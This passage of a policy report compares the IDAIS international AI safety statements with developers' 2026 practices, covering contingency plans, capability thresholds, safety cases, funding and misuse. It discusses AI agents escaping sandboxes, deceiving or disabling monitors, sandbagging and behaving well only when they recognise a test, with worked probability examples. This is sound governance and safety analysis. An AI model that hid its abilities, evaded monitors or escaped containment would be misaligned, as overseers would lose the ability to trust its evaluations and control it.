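Following the contingency plan, Singapore then orders the server company to freeze the accounts and keep the records, and Brazil switches the port to manual control. The Canadian company supplies a digital fingerprint of the model's files so that other countries can search for further copies. Afterwards, experts update the list of verified practices, which the signatories wanted them to revise regularly.

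The one-hour deadline, the fingerprint and the orders to the server company are invented details, because the signatories named the measures without working them out. Without registration, Singapore would find an unknown program and not know whom to contact. Without a tripwire, the Canadian company might spend the night consulting its lawyers about whether it had to report anything. And if the agent copied itself to a country outside the agreement, the plan would not apply there. That is a realistic worry, since Canada and Singapore both belonged to the network of safety institutes that met in San Francisco, but Brazil did not.

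OpenAI has since built something like a tripwire within one company. In July 2026 its agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and in August it described new rules. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) summarises them. Automated monitors watch what the models do, and OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern. If the alert points to a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the responsible teams have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Treating uncertainty as a reason to stop addresses the doubtful cases that the Venice signatories left open. The monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing cost of the activity it covers.

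Stopping a model is now the fastest step. In November 2026 OpenAI introduced a central switch for its research computers, which it described in *Control Room*. Each job receives an identity number, and the system that runs the models checks that the number is still valid before producing more output. According to *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026), output ends at most 35 seconds after somebody decides to stop a job, and if Control Room fails, all requests fail with it. If OpenAI's teams used both half-hours in full, the whole sequence would take an hour and 35 seconds, nearly all of it spent noticing and judging the problem. A chain that ran through two national authorities would probably take far longer. Control Room also works only on OpenAI's own machines, so in the imaginary incident a similar switch would stop the original agent in Canada but not the copy in Singapore.

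### Early-warning thresholds

Emergency plans deal with accidents that have already happened, and the safety assurance framework is meant to make accidents rare. The Beijing text had not specified whom developers must convince, and at Venice the signatories chose domestic authorities.

An early-warning threshold is a level of capability that suggests a model may cross a red line or come close to it. Most models would fall below the threshold and need only limited testing. Developers of models above it would need much stronger evidence.

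The threshold has to be some way below the red line. Suppose a regulator decides that a model crosses the line on cyberattacks once it can complete 60 of 100 practice break-ins. The developer tests the model every three months during training, and its score has never risen by more than 20 points between tests. Testers also tend to underestimate the model's ability by about 10 points because they do not find the best way to instruct it. The threshold should then be 60 − 20 − 10 = 30. A model that scores just under 30 may be capable of almost 40, and could be close to 60 by the next test. If progress speeds up, the developer has to test more often or accept a lower threshold, which would bring more harmless models under the strict rules.

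The signatories wanted to harmonise the "patchwork" of promises that companies had already made in their frontier AI safety policies. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, introduced the idea of such policies in 2023 and later counted twelve companies with one in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

OpenAI's policy is typical. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) set two levels of dangerous capability. A model at the High level needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development. OpenAI applied these levels to biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. It treated nuclear weapons, autonomous replication and "sandbagging" (deliberately doing badly in a test) as subjects for research, because it was still working out how the harm might arise and how to measure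 it. So OpenAI then had thresholds for only some of the Beijing red lines. The gap on sandbagging matters most, because a model that hides its ability can appear to be below every threshold.

Thresholds can work as early warnings when a company takes them seriously and acts before the evidence is conclusive. In August 2026, OpenAI had preliminary evidence that its Astra model might reach the Critical level for cyberattacks. Help Net Security reported that the company suspended one kind of training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold, partly because of this evidence and partly because of the Hugging Face incident.

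Later that year OpenAI suggested a more general metric, perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model that gives each next word a probability of one in eight, on average, has a perplexity of 8, and lower is better. Perplexity is easy to measure, and OpenAI considers it the closest approximation to a model's IQ. However, it does not show whether a model can help with a weapon, and companies can compare their figures only if they use the same text and split it into words in the same way. OpenAI wants to combine it with other evaluations. The Venice thresholds are harder to measure, but they concern particular dangers, and a regulator would know what they meant.

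### What a developer must show above the threshold

The Venice signatories thought that tests give only a coarse picture of a model and cannot guarantee safety, so they wanted a safety case for any model above the threshold. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used them. The signatories went further and asked for "a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community" that the design is safe.

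Copies of the Venice text also differ on this point. In the version that Gardels printed, the developer has to show a low probability of harm "in a transparent, explainable manner", and the word "quantitative" does not appear. The English text in 清华大学智能产业研究院's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:AI安全是“全球公共产品”,全球合作刻不容缓* (2024), a post by Ya-Qin Zhang's institute at Tsinghua University, has the same wording as the IDAIS text in the AGORA archive. Gardels may have worked from a draft. He also placed the first dialogue at Bletchley Park instead of Ditchley Park, so the other two copies are safer to rely on.

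A safety case would have to cover the company as well as the model. For sufficiently advanced systems, developers should discuss their incentives and lines of responsibility. For example, if a manager's bonus depends on the release date, a regulator would want to know whether that manager can overrule the safety team.

Independent auditors would check the developer's claims before release, with access to its staff, systems and records. States "could" also require independent experts to approve the safety case before further training or deployment. The signatories used "must" and "should" for most of the other duties, but here they left each state to decide whether outside experts could stop a training run.

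After release, developers and states would monitor how models behave, collect incidents in central databases and record where critical services had started to rely on AI. Automatic checks would test whether the assumptions behind the safety case still held, and shut a model down safely if someone ran it outside its approved environment. Like the Ditchley shutdown rule, these checks would do little to control a model that anybody can download, since the person running it could remove them.

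Finally, the signatories accepted that national frameworks would differ, and asked states to make them comparable and recognise one another's results. At present companies do much of the work of reconciling the frameworks themselves. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* uses "systemic risks" to cover both the "catastrophic risks" of a Californian law and the "systemic risks" of the EU's AI Act, so that one set of procedures can satisfy both. OpenAI would evidently prefer a common rule. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks* quotes its call for international standards with "shared definitions of high-quality evidence". Without such definitions, a Chinese regulator would have no reason to accept a safety case that an American one had approved.

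### A safety case for one red line

The following example of a safety case uses invented numbers. A developer wants its own staff to use a coding agent for a year, in about a million runs. It has to show that the agent will not copy itself to outside computers without approval, an act that would cross the Beijing red line on replication.

The agent works in a sandbox, a closed-off part of the developer's computers with no internet connection, and a second system monitors it. An unapproved copy can survive unnoticed only if, in the same run, the agent tries to copy itself, the attempt gets past the sandbox, and the monitor misses it. The developer tests each step separately. As with the Beijing red lines, if n trials produce no failures, the true failure rate is below about 3/n with 95 per cent confidence.

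| What has to go wrong | Trials without a failure | Highest plausible rate |
|---|---|---|
| The agent tries to copy itself | 3,000 ordinary runs | 1 in 1,000 |
| The attempt gets past the sandbox | 300 staged attempts | 1 in 100 |
| The monitor misses the escape | 60 staged escapes | 1 in 20 |

Multiplying the three rates gives one unnoticed copy in 2 million runs. Over a million runs, that means an expected 0.5 copies and about a 39 per cent chance of at least one, so the developer cannot rule out a serious risk even with perfect test results. It could run many more tests or seek approval for fewer runs. If the authority approves only 20,000 runs and then requires a new case, the highest plausible chance of an unnoticed copy falls to about 1 per cent.

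Reviewers would probably object first to the multiplication, which assumes that the monitor is as likely to catch a real escape as a staged one. An agent clever enough to escape the sandbox may also be clever enough to deceive the monitor. If the monitor missed every real escape, the rate would be one in 100,000 runs, and even the limited approval would carry a risk of about 18 per cent. Also, each limit holds with 95 per cent confidence, but all three together may hold with only 85 per cent.

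The automatic shutdown that the Venice signatories proposed would stop the agent if an assumption of the safety case no longer held. This would happen if somebody connected the sandbox to the internet, the monitor failed or the number of runs passed 20,000.

A strict reader of the Beijing text would still object, because its red line prohibits the ability to replicate, and the developer has shown only that the agent is unlikely to replicate in this setting. To satisfy that reader, testers would have to tell the agent to copy itself, give it every opportunity, and see it fail. That evidence is easier to understand, but it does not carry over to more capable models. For strong models, developers will have to rely on arguments about containment, whatever the Beijing wording.

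### Safety cases in 2026

As far as is publicly known, two years after Venice no developer claimed to have a safety case of the quality the signatories wanted. The clearest statement comes from OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), which argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally these documents would be full safety cases, but OpenAI called that "an aspirational north star" and acknowledged that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power would be hard.

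The guidelines cover training the model to behave, keeping it in a sandbox and monitoring it, much as in the imaginary case. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by the Chinese journalist 卜, describes the procedure. A colleague from outside the team writes a dissenting report that looks for flaws in the safety case, and the team has to answer it. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, any one of whom can veto the run. Auditors get enough access to check the argument. If somebody finds a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security vulnerability, OpenAI has to start a prepared plan for pausing all the affected runs. The leaders in charge of a run are accountable for its safety case, and this counts in their performance reviews.

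This is close to what the Venice signatories had in mind when they asked for incentives and accountability, but there are two large differences. OpenAI's own executives approve the safety case, whereas the signatories wanted developers to satisfy the state, and perhaps independent experts too. The guidelines also cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of a finished model inside or outside the company, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* noted. The signatories wanted safety cases mainly for deployment.

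By November OpenAI had put part of this into practice. Raj reported that every research job in which a model acts as an agent needed an approved safety case to run. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI also said that a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use and from there to release. These are the company's descriptions of its own conduct, and outsiders have little evidence to check them against. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the commentator thezvi was unsure that the guidelines would be enough, but thought them far better than existing practice if OpenAI carried them out.

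thezvi also mentioned a plan by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to form a standards body by early 2027. It could write a common definition of a good safety case, which does not yet exist, but a body run only by American developers would have trouble persuading a regulator in Beijing.

### Can anyone supply the numbers?

The obvious objection to the Venice demand is that science cannot yet produce a quantitative safety case for advanced AI. Aircraft engineers can multiply the failure rates of parts because similar parts have many years of flight records, and the next aircraft will use much the same ones. A new AI model has no such history and may fail in ways its predecessor never did. OpenAI gives a similar reason, "the emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability", for doubting that safety cases can soon be as rigorous as in older industries.

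The figures in the hypothetical case are also meaningless if the agent behaves well only because it has noticed the test. According to 卜, OpenAI asks training teams in its guidelines to track whether models recognise tests and adjust their behaviour, which suggests that the company regards this as a current problem.

Dropping the numbers could meet the objection, but it would lose their main benefit here, which is that reviewers can challenge them. The definition that Feakins and colleagues use would allow it, since it requires a structured and defensible argument, and an argument can be defensible without a probability at the end. In the imaginary case, though, the numbers made it clear that a 39 per cent risk remained even after flawless tests, and that the whole argument depended on the monitor. A developer who wrote only that "several strong layers of protection" kept the agent contained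 could have hidden both facts, perhaps without noticing them itself.

The safety cases depend on research that had yet to be done. The signatories wrote that "we have not yet developed the necessary science" to control advanced intelligence, and that deep, foundational research had to begin swiftly so that people could develop and validate the methods before advanced AI arrived.

This is a coherent answer, but the signatories did not spell out its consequence. If the research is late, nobody can produce a high-confidence case for a model above the threshold, and a regulator who applied the rule strictly would have to refuse every such model, which amounts to a moratorium of unknown length. A lenient regulator would accept the best case available, and the figures in it might be guesses stated with false precision. The signatories' insistence in Beijing that developers carry the burden of proof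 suggests the strict reading. It is uncertain whether all of them, especially those who worked for AI companies, would have signed a text that made this explicit.

Developers did not wait for the research. OpenAI kept building more capable models in 2026, although it admitted that November that it could not "fully rely on alignment to prevent harm" during research and was relying heavily on sandboxes and security instead. The quantitative demand is reasonable today for a contained model with a limited task, because people can attack the sandbox thousands of times and count the failures, which gives the developer usable figures. Nobody can yet honestly give a figure for a model that millions of people use for any purpose, so following the Venice rule would mean waiting until someone can.

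### The proposed funds

The signatories proposed a series of Global AI Safety and Verification Funds to pay for the research. The funds would support foundational safety research and verification methods that protect commercial and state secrets. These methods could let a state check a developer's test results, or confirm that the protections in a safety case were in place. Later, states might use them to check one another's claims, including declarations of large training runs. The signatories wanted international teams to develop the methods and test them for weaknesses, because a country is unlikely to trust a tool that only its rival has examined.

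The funds "should scale to a significant fraction" of global spending on AI research and development. This wording replaced the earlier demand for at least a third. Since either two or thirty per cent might count as significant, nobody can say whether a government has done its share.

But the request had also become harder to meet. Under the Ditchley statement, developers could have reached their third by spending money on their own staff. A company that pays into a fund for independent research gives up control of the money. Putting a third of the world's AI research budget into such funds would have been an enormous transfer, and the signatories may have chosen a vaguer figure to reach agreement. This is a guess, since they did not explain the change.

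The Venice statement is also inconsistent about who should fund the research. Its summary calls for funding from a wide range of governments and philanthropists to ensure independence, but the detailed section includes corporations among the funders. Company money would make a large fund far easier to build, but it would also give companies some influence over the researchers examining them. Funds could reduce that influence by mixing contributions and letting scientists choose the projects, but the statement proposes no such rules. It also does not propose giving the researchers access to the most capable models, although it recommends that access for auditors. Without it, even well-funded laboratories could be limited to studying older models.

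Governments' joint pledges were tiny by comparison. When the network of safety institutes first met, NIST, the American standards agency, announced more than $11 million for research on synthetic content, such as fake images and recordings. This money was for one topic and was not a first payment into the Venice funds, but it gives a sense of scale. $11 million would be 5 per cent of global spending on AI research and development only if that spending totalled $220 million. In July 2026 the Paris Peace Forum (2026) was still asking who would pay for public-interest research on how criminals and hostile states might misuse AI in cyberspace, and concluded that existing funding fell short of the need.

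## The Shanghai text of 2025 and the London text of 2026: deception, then misuse

The Shanghai signatories met in July 2025, ten months after Venice, and addressed the problem that an AI system may deceive the people who test it. Such deception could undermine every safety case. In London, nine months later, the signatories were more worried about people using AI to attack others. They mentioned loss of control, a main concern in Shanghai, only in their last paragraph.

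### What the Shanghai signatories claimed

The scientists released their statement, also known as the Shanghai Consensus, just before the 2025 World AI Conference opened in Shanghai. They warned of growing evidence that advanced future systems might deceive people and escape their control. They also made a stronger claim, that some AI systems "already demonstrate the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". Concordia AI's *Special Edition*, a newsletter issue on the conference, treats this shift to the present tense as the main novelty, since earlier IDAIS texts had mostly described the risks as future ones. Concordia's chief executive, Brian Tse, signed the statement.

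Capability and propensity need separate experiments. If testers tell a coding agent to switch off the program that monitors it, and it succeeds, they have shown a capability. To test for a propensity, they would give it an ordinary job, such as speeding up a slow server, and see whether it switches off the monitor anyway. The result depends on the set-up, because the agent has more reason to switch off the monitor if the monitor is visibly slowing the server. Propensities also vary in rate, and the signatories' sentence covers both an agent that disables its monitor once in 10,000 jobs and one that does so in every second job.

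The IDAIS organisers report that the statement includes several examples and case studies, but their summary does not identify them or give any rates. The sentence is therefore best read as claiming that at least a few systems behave this way. It does not claim that any system has escaped control or crossed the Beijing red line on deception, which only consistent deception would cross.

### Safety assurance and verifiable red lines

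The signatories asked for safety assurance from developers, global red lines, and research into safer ways of building AI. Concordia AI thinks much of this echoes the earlier statements, which is clearly true of safety assurance. According to IDAIS, states should require developers of advanced models to carry out rigorous evaluations and red teaming, and to monitor their models before and after release. The Beijing text already included red teaming, and the Venice text already included monitoring after release.

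NetEase's *WAIC 2025*, a post by a Chinese trade publication, adds third-party assessments, mandatory risk disclosure and a way to switch a model off at any time. The Ditchley signatories had also asked for third-party audits and shutdown procedures, but their shutdown rule applied to operators of a system that had crossed a red line. If the post is accurate, developers would now have to provide the switch before any red line is crossed. The post is the least reliable of the three accounts, so details found only in it are uncertain.

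The request for red lines changed more. The signatories wanted "Global Verifiable Red Lines" for actions that AI must never take, and Concordia AI's version adds the word "behavioral". Three of the five Beijing lines had prohibited an ability, so the sandboxed coding agent in the imaginary safety case had arguably crossed one already. Under a behavioural line, its developer would only have to show that it did not copy itself. Behavioural lines are therefore easier to apply to very capable models, which can do many dangerous things. They still need a rule for failed attempts, since a regulator would surely want to count an attempt by the agent to copy itself, even if the sandbox stopped it and nobody was harmed.

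Behavioural lines also depend on the system behaving normally during tests, and the signatories doubted that it would. Suppose an agent disables its monitor in 1 per cent of the jobs it treats as real, and never when it recognises a test. If it recognised no tests, 1,000 test runs would almost certainly expose it, because the chance of seeing no incident would be 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004 per cent. If it recognises nine tests out of ten, only 100 of those runs can expose it, and the chance of seeing no incident rises to 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. A regulator could easily certify this agent as safe after 1,000 runs without an incident.

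The Shanghai statement proposes an international body that would support the red lines by coordinating standards and verification. The Venice signatories had also proposed a coordinating body, but for emergency preparedness. NetEase calls the Shanghai version a "permanent global oversight body", which suggests much more power than IDAIS's own summary does.

That same week, at the opening of the World AI Conference, Chinese Premier Li Qiang announced plans for a different organisation, a global AI cooperation body that would probably have its headquarters in Shanghai. According to Concordia AI, its aims would be to promote cooperation on innovation, narrow the gap between countries in access to AI, and coordinate governance. Verification of red lines could fit under governance, but it was not one of the announced aims.

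### Safe-by-design research

Developers make a safe-by-design system safe from the start instead of adding protections later. Today they mostly train a model on huge amounts of text, then teach it to refuse harmful requests, put filters around it and monitor its users. Anyone who gets past these protections still has access to a dangerous model. A safe-by-design model would lack the dangerous ability, or its developers would have strong grounds before release for believing that the model could not use it.

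Andrew Yao, who signed the Shanghai text, gave one reason for this research a few days later. According to *AI’s Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says* (Jin, 2025), he regards safety as especially important for AI because AI lacks the theoretical guarantees of traditional algorithm design. Computer scientists can prove that a standard sorting program will put every possible list in order, but they cannot give a similar proof for a large AI model, partly because its behaviour comes from billions of numbers set in training instead of from rules that someone wrote down.

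Shanghai AI Laboratory, which co-hosted the meeting, presented two projects at the conference that show how wide the field is. In SafeWork-V1, its researchers are exploring formal verification, or mathematical proof that a program meets its specification, for code that AI agents write. If an agent writes the software for a hospital pump, a proof could show that the pump will never exceed the maximum dose, whatever went on inside the agent. The proof would cover only the software, so the agent might still do something harmful elsewhere. In SafeWork-R1, the laboratory rewarded a model for safety during the later stages of its training, and it claims that the model developed "intrinsic safety reasoning". This training may make the model better behaved, but it is much closer to what companies already do and does not provide the kind of guarantee that Yao found missing.

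The Beijing signatories had already accepted mathematical proofs and quantitative guarantees as evidence of safety, and the Venice signatories had called for foundational research. In Shanghai the emphasis seems to have moved from checking finished systems to building them differently. Deception is a good reason for this shift, because good test results are weaker evidence of safety if a model can recognise the test.

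However, nobody has yet shown that a general-purpose model built on these principles can compete with the best ordinary ones. If safer designs are less capable or arrive later, companies in a race will not adopt them voluntarily. The signatories also proposed safety assurance and red lines, which would apply in the meantime. IDAIS presents safe-by-design systems as one example of a safe approach to development and does not rule out others.

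### Money and emergencies in the Shanghai text

NetEase reports that the signatories wanted governments and companies to invest in safe AI, but gives no amount. Neither IDAIS nor Concordia AI mentions the one-third share of spending that the Ditchley and Beijing statements called for. All three also omit the contingency plan and funds from the Venice statement. The full statement may contain details that the summaries omit, but at least one of them would probably have mentioned a new global fund.

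The signatories may have dropped emergency planning, but they had not lost interest in it. During the conference, Concordia AI ran a workshop on early warning and crisis coordination for advanced AI with several partners, including the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance, whose directors, Robert Trager and Xue Lan, signed the Shanghai text. The conference also published an action plan that called for emergency response and shared platforms for mutually recognised safety tests. Concordia AI doubts the plan's practical effect, because it was issued in the conference's name rather than the central government's and no agency was responsible for carrying it out.

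### The London forecast

The signatories in London were concerned with criminals, terrorists and lone individuals, whom they called non-state actors. They thought AI was making such people more dangerous by letting those with little skill do harm and by raising the maximum harm anyone could do. The copy of the statement published by Tsinghua University gives the example of cyberattacks that shut down hospitals, water supplies, power grids, financial markets or air traffic control. Such attacks once required well-resourced organisations.

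They also forecast that within a year, by about April 2027, non-state actors with "minimal capacity" would gain access to "certain state-level cyberattack capabilities". They thought some damage was already likely because preparation had lagged, but hoped that urgent work could keep it from affecting whole societies. At the end of the statement, they went slightly further and said they expected "significant damage".

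Giving a date was bold for an IDAIS statement, but the forecast will be hard to judge. It is about access to capabilities, so it could come true without a successful attack. "Certain" capabilities might mean a single technique, and the signatories did not define "minimal capacity" or "state-level". A fairer test would be whether amateurs using a publicly available model can break into a practice network that only a government team could have broken into a few years ago.

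The evidence in the statement is strongest for cyberattacks. The signatories wrote that frontier systems could finish coding work in hours that would take expert teams weeks, and could find and exploit weaknesses in the most closely examined software in the world, including every major operating system and browser. Ten days before the meeting, Anthropic had restricted access to its Claude Mythos Preview model for similar reasons, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly*. The signatories did not name any model.

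### Priorities against cyberattacks

Under the most demanding proposal, governments and developers would jointly set thresholds for cyber capability. A model that reached one would have to undergo testing and might have to wait before wider release. A "legal compact" would make this binding. Developers would help write the rule, whereas at Venice they had to prove their case to the authorities. This would give them some influence over how strict the rule is, but they also know more than regulators about what their models can do.

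Delaying a model's release gives defenders time to repair their systems. The signatories wanted developers to give verified defenders early access so that they could use the model to find weaknesses in their own software before attackers had access to it. If a new model finds 300 serious flaws in a widely used program and the maintainers can repair ten a day, the repairs will take 30 days, and customers will then need time to install them. A delay matters even more for a model that anyone can download.

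Some organisations cannot use this time well. A hospital may depend on a scanner whose maker no longer updates the software, so no fix will come. For such cases the signatories wanted public investment in replacing old systems, in defensive uses of AI, in formal verification and in programming languages that prevent common memory errors. This would take years, but under the forecast governments had only one, so most of the protection would have to come from the early measures at first.

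For the most capable models, developers would check users' identities and monitor for misuse. The signatories asked developers to protect privacy, but did not explain who should decide which defenders count as verified. This could become a serious problem between countries, because an American company might give early access to an American bank and refuse it to a Chinese bank that runs the same software, leaving the Chinese bank exposed when the model becomes public. The signatories considered it essential for the main AI jurisdictions to have arrangements for sharing signs of attacks, and they welcomed cooperation with police forces and Interpol. Neither measure would require a company to give foreign defenders access to its model.

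### Priorities against biological misuse

The signatories expected biological misuse to follow more slowly. They wrote that in two years frontier systems had gone from scoring well below experts with doctorates to outscoring them on open-ended questions, experimental plans and laboratory troubleshooting. In controlled studies, people using AI wrote substantially better virology protocols (step-by-step instructions for experiments) than people with only internet access. There was less evidence that AI helped with practical laboratory work. As of mid-2025, it could help non-experts with "some steps", far short of what growing and releasing a dangerous virus would require.

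For models that companies run on their own servers, the signatories asked for stronger refusals, identity checks and better classifiers, which are programs that try to tell a legitimate biologist from someone planning an attack. These protections do little for a model that anyone can download, because users can cheaply retrain it to stop refusing, as the 2023 fine-tuning experiment showed.

The signatories therefore recommended filtering the training data of open models. Developers would remove dangerous information about pathogens before training, so that a user who removed the refusals could get less of it from the model. This is close to safe-by-design, although the London text doesn't use the phrase. A determined user can restore the knowledge by training the model further on the missing material, so the signatories also wanted governments to help secure the most worrying datasets. They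 expected filtering to slow the spread of dangerous capabilities but did not consider it a lasting solution by itself.

Governments would build their own capacity to test whether a model helps experts or beginners misuse biology. The signatories compared the oversight they wanted to biosafety levels, under which laboratories take stricter precautions with more dangerous organisms. A model that might give substantial help would go to the authorities early, so that the developer did not decide alone.

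The signatories called for compulsory screening of DNA orders, coordinated between countries, as an immediate priority. Companies that make DNA to order can check whether a requested sequence comes from a dangerous pathogen and who wants it. Without coordination, an attacker could order from the country with the weakest rules. Screening does not depend on controlling AI, so it works whichever model the attacker used, including one that nobody registered or tested. The signatories also asked for investment in detecting and containing outbreaks, especially in regions where such defences are weak.

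### What the London signatories kept and left out

| Earlier proposal | Shanghai, in the published accounts | London |
|---|---|---|
| Registration of advanced models | No mention | No mention |
| Red lines | Global, verifiable and about behaviour | No mention |
| Capability thresholds | No mention | For cyberattacks, with tiers of oversight for biology |
| Testing before release | Yes | Yes, with delayed release where needed |
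| Checks by outsiders | Third-party assessment, in NetEase only | Evaluation by governments |
| Contingency plan | No mention | No mention, but sharing of data on cyber threats |
| Safety funding | Investment, no amount | Public money for research on safeguards, no amount |
| International body | For standards and verification | No new body, but work with existing ones such as Interpol |

The absence of red lines reflects a change in policy as well as wording. In Beijing, the signatories wanted to prohibit systems with the most dangerous cyber and weapons capabilities. By London, they accepted that some frontier systems could already carry out offensive operations, and asked who should be allowed to use them. They would also limit access to dangerous biological capabilities to vetted researchers until broader defences were ready.

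The London signatories had a practical reason to prefer access control to a ban. Defenders need the strongest tools to find weaknesses before attackers do, and a ban would deprive them of those tools. Access control is also something companies can do this year. But the systems the signatories described were at least close to the Beijing red line on cyberattacks, depending on how one reads "autonomously" and "serious", and the signatories did not discuss whether any had crossed it. If a red line becomes a rule about access once systems approach it, developers have less reason to take the next one seriously.

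The historical comparisons had also changed. The Beijing text began with the Cold War, when scientists and governments worked together to avert nuclear war. The London text used the Chernobyl accident, which damaged the nuclear industry for decades even though modern reactors are far safer. This argument is aimed at people who want AI to succeed commercially, and it doesn't require them to worry about human extinction.

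### Why misuse replaced deception

The best-documented explanation for the shift from deception to misuse is that the organisers gave each meeting its own theme. IDAIS presents the Shanghai meeting as a discussion of deception, and Tsinghua University describes London as a discussion of how to stop AI-enabled attacks from harming whole societies. A topic's absence from the later text therefore does not show that it had become less important. The London signatories called the trouble with cyberattacks a warning about later risks, including loss of control. It remains unclear why each theme was chosen, and the organisers' website announced a fifth meeting for early 2026 without naming its subject.

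New evidence probably explains part of the choice of theme. The signatories wrote that the potential for harm was "currently most acute in the cyber domain". According to ASIS International, the International AI Safety Report 2026 found that criminal groups and state-sponsored attackers were actively using general-purpose AI in cyberattacks. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the report, is also a founder of IDAIS, so the report is not entirely independent evidence. If the organisers planned their meeting in the usual way, Anthropic's announcement came too late to have suggested the theme, but it may have influenced the forecast.

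Other researchers were moving in the same direction. A month after London, scientists met in Singapore to revise a separate list of research priorities, the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). The *Singapore Consensus* lists the growth of misuse and the spread of more capable autonomous agents among its reasons for the update. The group therefore added misuse while keeping autonomy, which suggests that the evidence did not require choosing between them.

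IDAIS had also warned about misuse before. The Ditchley text, as published by the Center for Human-Compatible AI, warned that malicious actors could easily get round safety filters and that AI might soon help terrorists develop weapons of mass destruction. At Venice the signatories said that misuse, like loss of control, could cause a catastrophe, according to Tsinghua University's Institute for AI Industry Research. In 2026 the London signatories regarded part of that danger as already present, much as the Shanghai signatories had with deception.

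The third possibility is that misuse by non-state actors was easier to agree on. Chinese and American participants can all condemn a criminal who attacks a hospital, and the London signatories called the threat "common". Their definition of non-state actors leaves out governments, although the international report had found that state-sponsored attackers also used AI. Including state-sponsored attackers would have meant discussing the participants' own governments, so the desire for agreement may well explain the omission. However, Tsinghua University's accounts of the meeting describe no disagreement or bargaining over the text.

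It is a poorer explanation for why deception is missing, because the participants in Shanghai had agreed on a whole statement about deception. Chinese officials were also discussing human control. At a conference in 2025, Li Qiang said that AI should always remain under human control, and Zheng Nanning, an academician who had briefed the Chinese leadership that April, warned that AI in charge of its own training could exceed human control. In July 2026, the chair's statement of the World Artificial Intelligence Conference called for preventing malicious use and for keeping AI under human control in the same paragraph.

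## Which proposals the statements present as joint work

Signatories of an IDAIS statement endorse all of its proposals, but many proposals, such as national registers of AI models, would not require people from different countries to work together. The proposals fall into four classes, depending on who would have to act: research that people from several countries do together, rules or bodies that states set up together, parallel duties that each state performs at home, and duties of developers.

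### The sorting rule

This report classifies each proposal first by the actor the signatories named. A proposal addressed to a company that builds or releases AI systems is a developer duty. This sometimes divides a single policy in two. The Ditchley signatories wrote that governments "should require" audits, which would be a law for each government to pass, and that developers "should demonstrate" that their systems will not cross red lines, which is a developer duty.

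If the actors are governments or scientists, a task counts as a parallel duty when one country could finish it while every other country did nothing, even if it would be more useful once others joined in. Otherwise, the task is joint. A joint task counts as joint research if it produces knowledge, and as a joint rule or body if it produces an agreement, an institution or a plan.

Cooperative wording alone does not make a proposal joint work. In London, the signatories wanted governments and developers to "jointly establish" thresholds for cyber capability, but a government could do this with only its own companies. The signatories did not specify whether the "legal compact" that would make the thresholds binding would be a treaty or a domestic arrangement. The thresholds therefore count as a parallel duty.

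The word "we" doesn't identify who would do the work either. The Beijing signatories wrote that "we" should immediately introduce domestic registration, which scientists have no power to do, so the word must mean something like society in general. They also used "we" for developing ways to test the red lines, so readers can't tell from the text whether they expected Chinese and Western researchers to do that work together. The table below omits proposals without an identifiable actor, including the Beijing tests, the early-warning thresholds from Venice and the safe-by-design research from Shanghai.

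### Two hard cases

The Venice signatories left each state to write its own safety assurance framework, but added that "states should collaborate" on recognising one another's results. Similarly, countries test their own drivers but can agree to accept each other's licences.

Under the rule, this proposal is only partly joint. Writing a framework is a parallel duty, because Canada can write one whatever Japan does. Mutual recognition is a joint rule, because it needs at least two consenting states. It may also need considerable preparation. For example, one country might allow at most one dangerous answer in 10,000 attempts, while another requires 900 acceptable answers to 1,000 set questions. Neither result can be converted into the other, so officials would have to agree in advance on a measure that both countries recorded. The signatories thought that an international body might later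 help to enforce the national frameworks. That body would be joint, but writing the frameworks would remain a parallel duty.

The Beijing statement is the other hard case. Its signatories asked for "domestic registration" of large models and training runs, and wanted domestic regulators to adopt "globally aligned requirements" against crossing the red lines. Registration is clearly a duty for each state to carry out in parallel. The aligned requirements are harder to classify, because someone has to produce the common standard.

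The requirements that the signatories asked regulators to "adopt" still count as a parallel duty, because a regulator can adopt them alone. Laws can become aligned without any joint work if one country sets a limit and others copy it until most of the world has the same rule. The international audit in the next sentence of the statement counts as a joint rule, because a country cannot carry out an international audit of itself. The loss of market access for countries that fail is part of the same joint rule.

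One could reasonably object that an audit requires an agreed standard, so the aligned requirements must also be joint. Accepting this would move one row of the table from the parallel duties to the joint rules, but would not affect the rows on research, funding or model evaluation.

### The proposals by class

The wording used here to identify joint proposals comes from the English versions of the statements. The Ditchley text is the one published by the Center for Human-Compatible AI, the Beijing and Venice texts are from the AGORA archive, and the London text is from Tsinghua University. The differences between copies of the Venice statement do not seem to matter here. In Gardels's copy, too, developers answer to "domestic authorities" and states may enforce the rules "mutually".

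The Shanghai rows are less certain because their wording comes from the organisers' summary in *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, and a difference of one word in a summary can change a proposal's class. For example, the London signatories recommended that states "commit to prevention efforts", which each state could do alone. Tsinghua University's English news report used the phrase "coordinated prevention efforts", which sounds like joint work.

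| Proposal | Statement | Deciding words | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network of safety research and governance institutions | Ditchley | "global network" | Joint research |
| Visiting researchers, conferences and workshops | Beijing | "collaborations" | Joint research |
| Research on verification methods | Venice | "international collaborations" | Joint research |
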